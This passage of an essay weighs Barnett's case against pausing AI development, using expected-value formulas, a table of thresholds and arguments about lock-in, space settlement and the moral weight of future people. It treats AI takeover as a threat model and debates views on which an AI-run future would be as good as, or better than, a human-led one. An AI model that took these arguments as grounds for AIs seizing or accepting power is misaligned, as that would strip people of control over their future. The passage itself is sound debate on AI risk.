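The cut in takeover risk is how much the pause lowers the chance that a takeover ever happens. If the effect of preventing a takeover is permanent, the benefit of the pause is this cut multiplied by 1 − *v*, the share of long-run value that a takeover destroys. If preventing a takeover improves only the first tenth of the future, the share that lasts is 0.1, and the benefit is a tenth as large.

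If a ten-year pause cuts the risk by one percentage point, the effect is permanent and the future lasts a billion years, the gain is 0.01 × (1 − *v*) and the loss is 0.00000001. The pause is then worthwhile unless *v* is within one millionth of 1. By this calculation, the gain would be 10,000 times the loss even for someone who thinks an AI-run future would be worth 99% as much as a human-led one (*v* = 0.99), and who might therefore call themselves indifferent between the two.

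The table shows how the threshold changes with the length of the future. The last row uses Greenblatt's estimate of the resources lost each year.

| Assumption about the future | Share lost to a ten-year delay | The pause is worthwhile if *v* is below |
|---|---|---|
| It lasts 10,000 years | One thousandth | 0.9 |
| It lasts a million years | One hundred-thousandth | 0.999 |
| It lasts 500 million years | One fifty-millionth | 0.999998 |
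| It lasts a billion years | One hundred-millionth | 0.999999 |
| Delay loses one part in 10 billion a year | One billionth | 0.9999999 |

David Denkenberger made a similar objection in the discussion under Barnett's essay. He said the argument works only if the two futures differ in value by less than one part in a billion, and probably by far less, which he thought extremely unlikely. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett had called the value of alignment work "plausibly approximately neutral" for a total utilitarian. But two futures can be approximately equal in value and still differ by more than Denkenberger's threshold allows, because the total value at stake is so large.

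If *v* is above 1, preventing a takeover makes the long-run future worse, so a total utilitarian should oppose the pause however likely takeover is. At *v* = 1.01, the same calculation would justify a ten-year delay that made takeover one percentage point *more* likely. Anyone who opposes a pause because they think AIs would do better than humans should accept that delay too.

The formula assumes that the pause does no other lasting damage. *Beyond Existential Risk* shows why this matters with an example. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by terrorists with biological weapons from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future permanently 5% less valuable. The future would be worth 99% of its potential without the government and 95% with it, so the safer choice is worse. A pause could have the same problem. If *v* is 0.5, a pause that cuts takeover risk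 by one percentage point gains 0.5% of the future's value. If enforcing it left behind institutions that permanently reduced that value by 1%, the pause would do more harm than good.

A pause also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers. A participant in Barnett's 2024 thread suggested that faster AI might help humanity get through its most dangerous period before a nuclear war or a pandemic destroyed it. On this view, acceleration could be right even if it made takeover more likely and takeover would be bad. Suppose those dangers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation each year, and advanced AI would remove them. A ten-year pause then reduces the future's expected value by about a thousandth, 100,000 times the loss from delay alone. If the pause cuts takeover risk by one percentage point, it is worthwhile only if *v* is below 0.9. This is a serious argument against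 a long pause, and it doesn't depend on the indifference premise.

If the pause has no drawbacks like these, an opponent who accepts that it would make takeover less likely has three arguments left: that *v* is at least 1 in expectation, that the effects of preventing a takeover fade over time, or that astronomical sums shouldn't decide policy. Barnett offers some support for all three.

### Ignorance about AI's values

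Barnett argues that an AI civilisation could be far better than a human one or far worse, and that we have little evidence either way. He would therefore suspend judgement instead of assuming that humans would do better. One reader accused him of shifting the burden of proof, and said such uncertainty should leave us with a wide range of estimates for the relative value of AIs and humans.

The expected value of *v* can be 1 even if its possible values range widely. If *v* is equally likely to be 0 or 2, for example, preventing a takeover brings no long-run benefit on average. But if the chance of 0 is 51%, the expected value drops to 0.98, and the expected benefit of the one-point cut in risk is 20,000 times the loss from a ten-year delay. If the chance of 0 is 49%, preventing a takeover does harm on the same scale. We have some evidence about the odds, including what AIs learn from human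 writing and which kinds of AI are most likely to seize power. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that evidence left the expected value within a millionth of 1, though somebody with no evidence should perhaps treat the odds as exactly even.

Barnett thinks it would be a mistake to commit to a pause just because the odds seem to be 51 to 49 in its favor. He says people who reasoned like that would keep changing their policies as their fragile estimates shifted. This is a good reason to distrust the calculation, but it doesn't show that *v* is 1.

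It may also be a reason to learn more before doing anything irreversible. In the example with even odds, people who could find out which kind of AI they were dealing with could keep control if *v* were 0 and hand it over if *v* were 2. The future would then be worth 1.5 on average. Barnett worries that a delay might instead entrench human values that are worse than the AIs' values would have been. But even if people learned nothing, or refused to hand over control whatever they learned, the future would still be worth 1, the same as the average under AI rule.

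Barnett is also sceptical of caution as a general rule. He knows of no historical case where slowing down before a major change clearly proved right, and he sees no reason to think Britain should have industrialised more slowly. A participant in the 2024 thread replied that the Industrial Revolution may have gone well overall, but that caution could still have been the right attitude when nobody knew how it would turn out.

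### Is it wrong to prefer human values?

Other readers saw no need to be neutral. One wrote that AIs would probably not care about the things humans care about, so a universe under their control would be worse "by our lights". Barnett asked who "our" referred to. "Our values" could mean one person's values, those of everyone alive today, or those of humanity across all generations, and these often conflict. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see whether they still sounded reasonable.

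Barnett's substitution is a good test of whether someone prefers a future only because of who runs it, but it is less effective against someone who cares about what that future contains. A person who wants a future with friendship, curiosity and fairness can be just as happy with an AI civilisation that has all three, in which case they aren't favouring a species. They may still think *v* is low, because they doubt that AIs which seized power would care about any of these things.

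The same reader also defended partiality by arguing that people alive today have no right to trade away the next few generations' influence over the future, because they have inherited institutions, contracts and customs of inheritance that bind them to those generations. Since this argument is about what we owe particular people, it could count against handing the world to AIs even if *v* were above 1.

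Barnett is right that these preferences go beyond impartial utilitarianism, and that anyone who relies on them should say so. But that doesn't make the preferences mistaken. His own view isn't fully impartial either, since he cares more about his family, friends and other living people than about strangers who may never exist. He has also written that morality "can be anything we want it to be", which gives him little basis for telling people that it is wrong to want human values to survive.

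### Would the difference last?

Barnett asks supporters of a pause to show that it would have a permanent and predictable effect on the far future. He says that experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty years, so nobody can credibly claim to know what an AI policy will do over billions of years. Hardly anyone would agree to a catastrophic war because somebody had calculated that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years.

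Barnett doubts that preventing a takeover would have lasting effects, because humans may lose control later anyway. He told Denkenberger that stopping a takeover today might only extend human control over Earth for a period extremely brief by astronomical standards. If so, the share of the effect that lasts is tiny. With *v* at 0.5, the one-point cut in risk and the ten-year delay, the difference must last more than 2,000 of the billion years for the pause to be worthwhile. The long-run argument for the pause fails if humans would lose control within a century anyway to AIs no better than the ones they had stopped.

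Denkenberger replied that he also thinks humanity will probably lose control eventually, but that a high probability isn't certainty. If the chance of losing control is 99%, the expected share of the effect that lasts is still 0.01, and the pause is worthwhile unless *v* is within one ten-thousandth of 1. Denkenberger said the stakes would be astronomical even at 99.9999999%. That is true, but the loss from delay would also be astronomical. At that probability, the ten-year pause would lose at least 1,000 times what it gained, even if an AI-run future were worth nothing. For the pause to be worthwhile at *v* = 0.5, the chance of a permanent difference must exceed about 1 in 500,000.

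Preventing a takeover could also have lasting benefits even if humans later lose control. They might use the extra time to work out which AIs would make good successors, and then hand over to those. AIs would run the long-run future in either case, but it could be a much better one. Barnett's argument therefore depends on both the claim that AIs will eventually be in charge and the claim that the later AIs would be no better than the earlier ones would have been.

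*Beyond Existential Risk* partly agrees with Barnett. It says that if the effects of everything except the end of civilisation eventually fade, people who care about the long run should simply try to keep a civilisation of human origin going. They would then have no long-run reason to work on AI alignment, because AIs that killed everyone would keep such a civilisation going.

But other effects could also last, according to the essay. It says *lock-in*, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction. AIs that enforce a constitution could cause this. Human officials die, retire and change their minds, but AIs could copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places, and check their goals against the original version. Whoever wrote their instructions could therefore keep shaping society long after dying.

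Lock-in could also happen as civilisation spreads into space. Star systems are so far apart that even a much stronger attacker might be unable to take one from its owners, who could shield it with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first group to settle a system might then keep it, and preserve the group's values there, indefinitely. Fairly small events beforehand could have permanent results. A dictator secure for only ten years might use that time to become secure for another twenty, and in those twenty gain AI that could keep the regime in place for ever.

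These decisions could come in quick succession. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People would have to settle the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space with little time to think, and some of their decisions would be hard to reverse. Slowing AI down might make takeover less likely and also improve these decisions, but the formula leaves out the second benefit.

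Nobody has seen an institution last a million years, so lock-in is plausible but has no direct evidence. Still, Barnett asks supporters of a pause to demonstrate a permanent effect, which is much more than the calculation requires. At *v* = 0.5, they need only a chance of more than 1 in 500,000 that the effect is permanent. He could answer that nobody should seriously harm living people for such a small chance, however large the possible benefit. That is a reasonable position, but it is an objection to relying on astronomical sums, and it would still apply if lock-in were quite likely.

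In the 2024 thread, Barnett also complained that people compare the long-run effects of AI safety work with only the short-run effects of acceleration. If today's choices can last, faster AI might make a very large population with low incomes more likely to become permanent, which total utilitarians generally prefer to a small, rich population. His complaint is fair, but it supports estimating both long-run effects rather than setting both at zero. One participant agreed that we should expect effects to wash out unless there is a reason to think otherwise, but argued that the first generation to build advanced AI probably has much more influence than the millionth over how many conscious machines there will be in a trillion years.

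### Refusing to let the future outweigh the living

Someone who shares Barnett's moral objection to letting the interests of possible people overwhelm those of living people can reject a long pause even if *v* is 0 and the effects of takeover would be permanent.

Barnett supports the objection with a choice between two imaginary futures. In one, everyone alive gets 100 years in utopia, then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a completely new set of humans takes their place. He expects most people to prefer the first, even though humanity dies out in it. He is probably right, and this preference would show that people care a great deal about those now living, but not that they care nothing about what comes afterwards. If a third future offered 100 years in utopia followed by more generations of humans,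 many people would presumably prefer it to the one with the aliens, and would give up something to get it.

The moral objection is also hard to reconcile with the replacement argument. In 2024, Barnett said he agreed with Bostrom's reasoning about pure extinction risks such as a huge asteroid. If astronomical numbers of future lives can justify great sacrifices to stop an asteroid, they can also justify sacrifices to prevent a takeover that would destroy even a small part of the same future. If they can't justify such sacrifices at all, then whether AIs would carry on after humans makes no difference to the policy. Barnett may have changed his mind, or he may want to give future people some weight without letting them dominate the decision.

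One way to limit their weight is to claim that there is an upper limit to how good a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a utopia of a hundred billion happy, free people on a restored Earth. By common sense, if this future were guaranteed, it would be wrong to accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a chance at a better one, however good. If that utopia is close to the limit, an AI-run future might come close too by setting aside a small part of the universe for good lives, and *v* could be near 1 even if the AIs wasted everything else, as long as the waste did no harm. The essay argues that even if goodness has a limit, badness probably doesn't, since making a hell ten times larger seems to make it many times worse.

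Another way is to give the long-run future a fixed weight. Someone might decide, for example, that losing all of it would be as bad as the deaths of the eight billion people alive now. The one-year delay discussed earlier cuts takeover risk by one percentage point. If a takeover would kill half of humanity and the survivors would lose nothing, the delay saves 40 million of the people alive now and loses up to 62 million. The long-run benefit adds the equivalent of 80 million × (1 − *v*) lives saved, so the total benefit exceeds 62 million if *v* is below about 0.73.

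For this person, it matters whether *v* is 0.5 or 0.9, but a difference of a millionth is irrelevant. The indifference premise is therefore most useful to people who give the future moderate weight. They can reject this delay if they think *v* is roughly 1, but they should support it if they accept Greenblatt's 10–30%.

### Low risk and ineffective pauses

Barnett also opposes a pause because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that a delay wouldn't make extinction much less likely. One reader commented on the essay to ask how much his conclusion depends on the view that replacement wouldn't be bad in the long run. It needn't depend on that view if he is right that a pause wouldn't help, because a pause that doesn't reduce takeover risk has no benefit in the formula, whatever *v* is. If AI becomes safer mainly through wide use, as he believes, a pause might even raise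 the risk. People who think takeover would be terrible would then have the most reason to oppose a pause.

A low risk of takeover is a weaker argument against a pause for someone who accepts the astronomical calculation. Another reader guessed that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years is 1 in 10 million. Suppose the chance of takeover is equally small and a ten-year pause would remove all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, the pause would still be worthwhile if *v* were below 0.9. For people alive today, the same pause would prevent at most 800 expected deaths and could lead to up to 620 million.

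Critics of Barnett can make the opposite mistake. If they convince him that *v* is only 0.2, they will have answered his replacement argument, but he could still believe that takeover is unlikely and that a pause wouldn't prevent it. To change his mind about those claims, they would need evidence about how AIs behave and what researchers could achieve during a pause.
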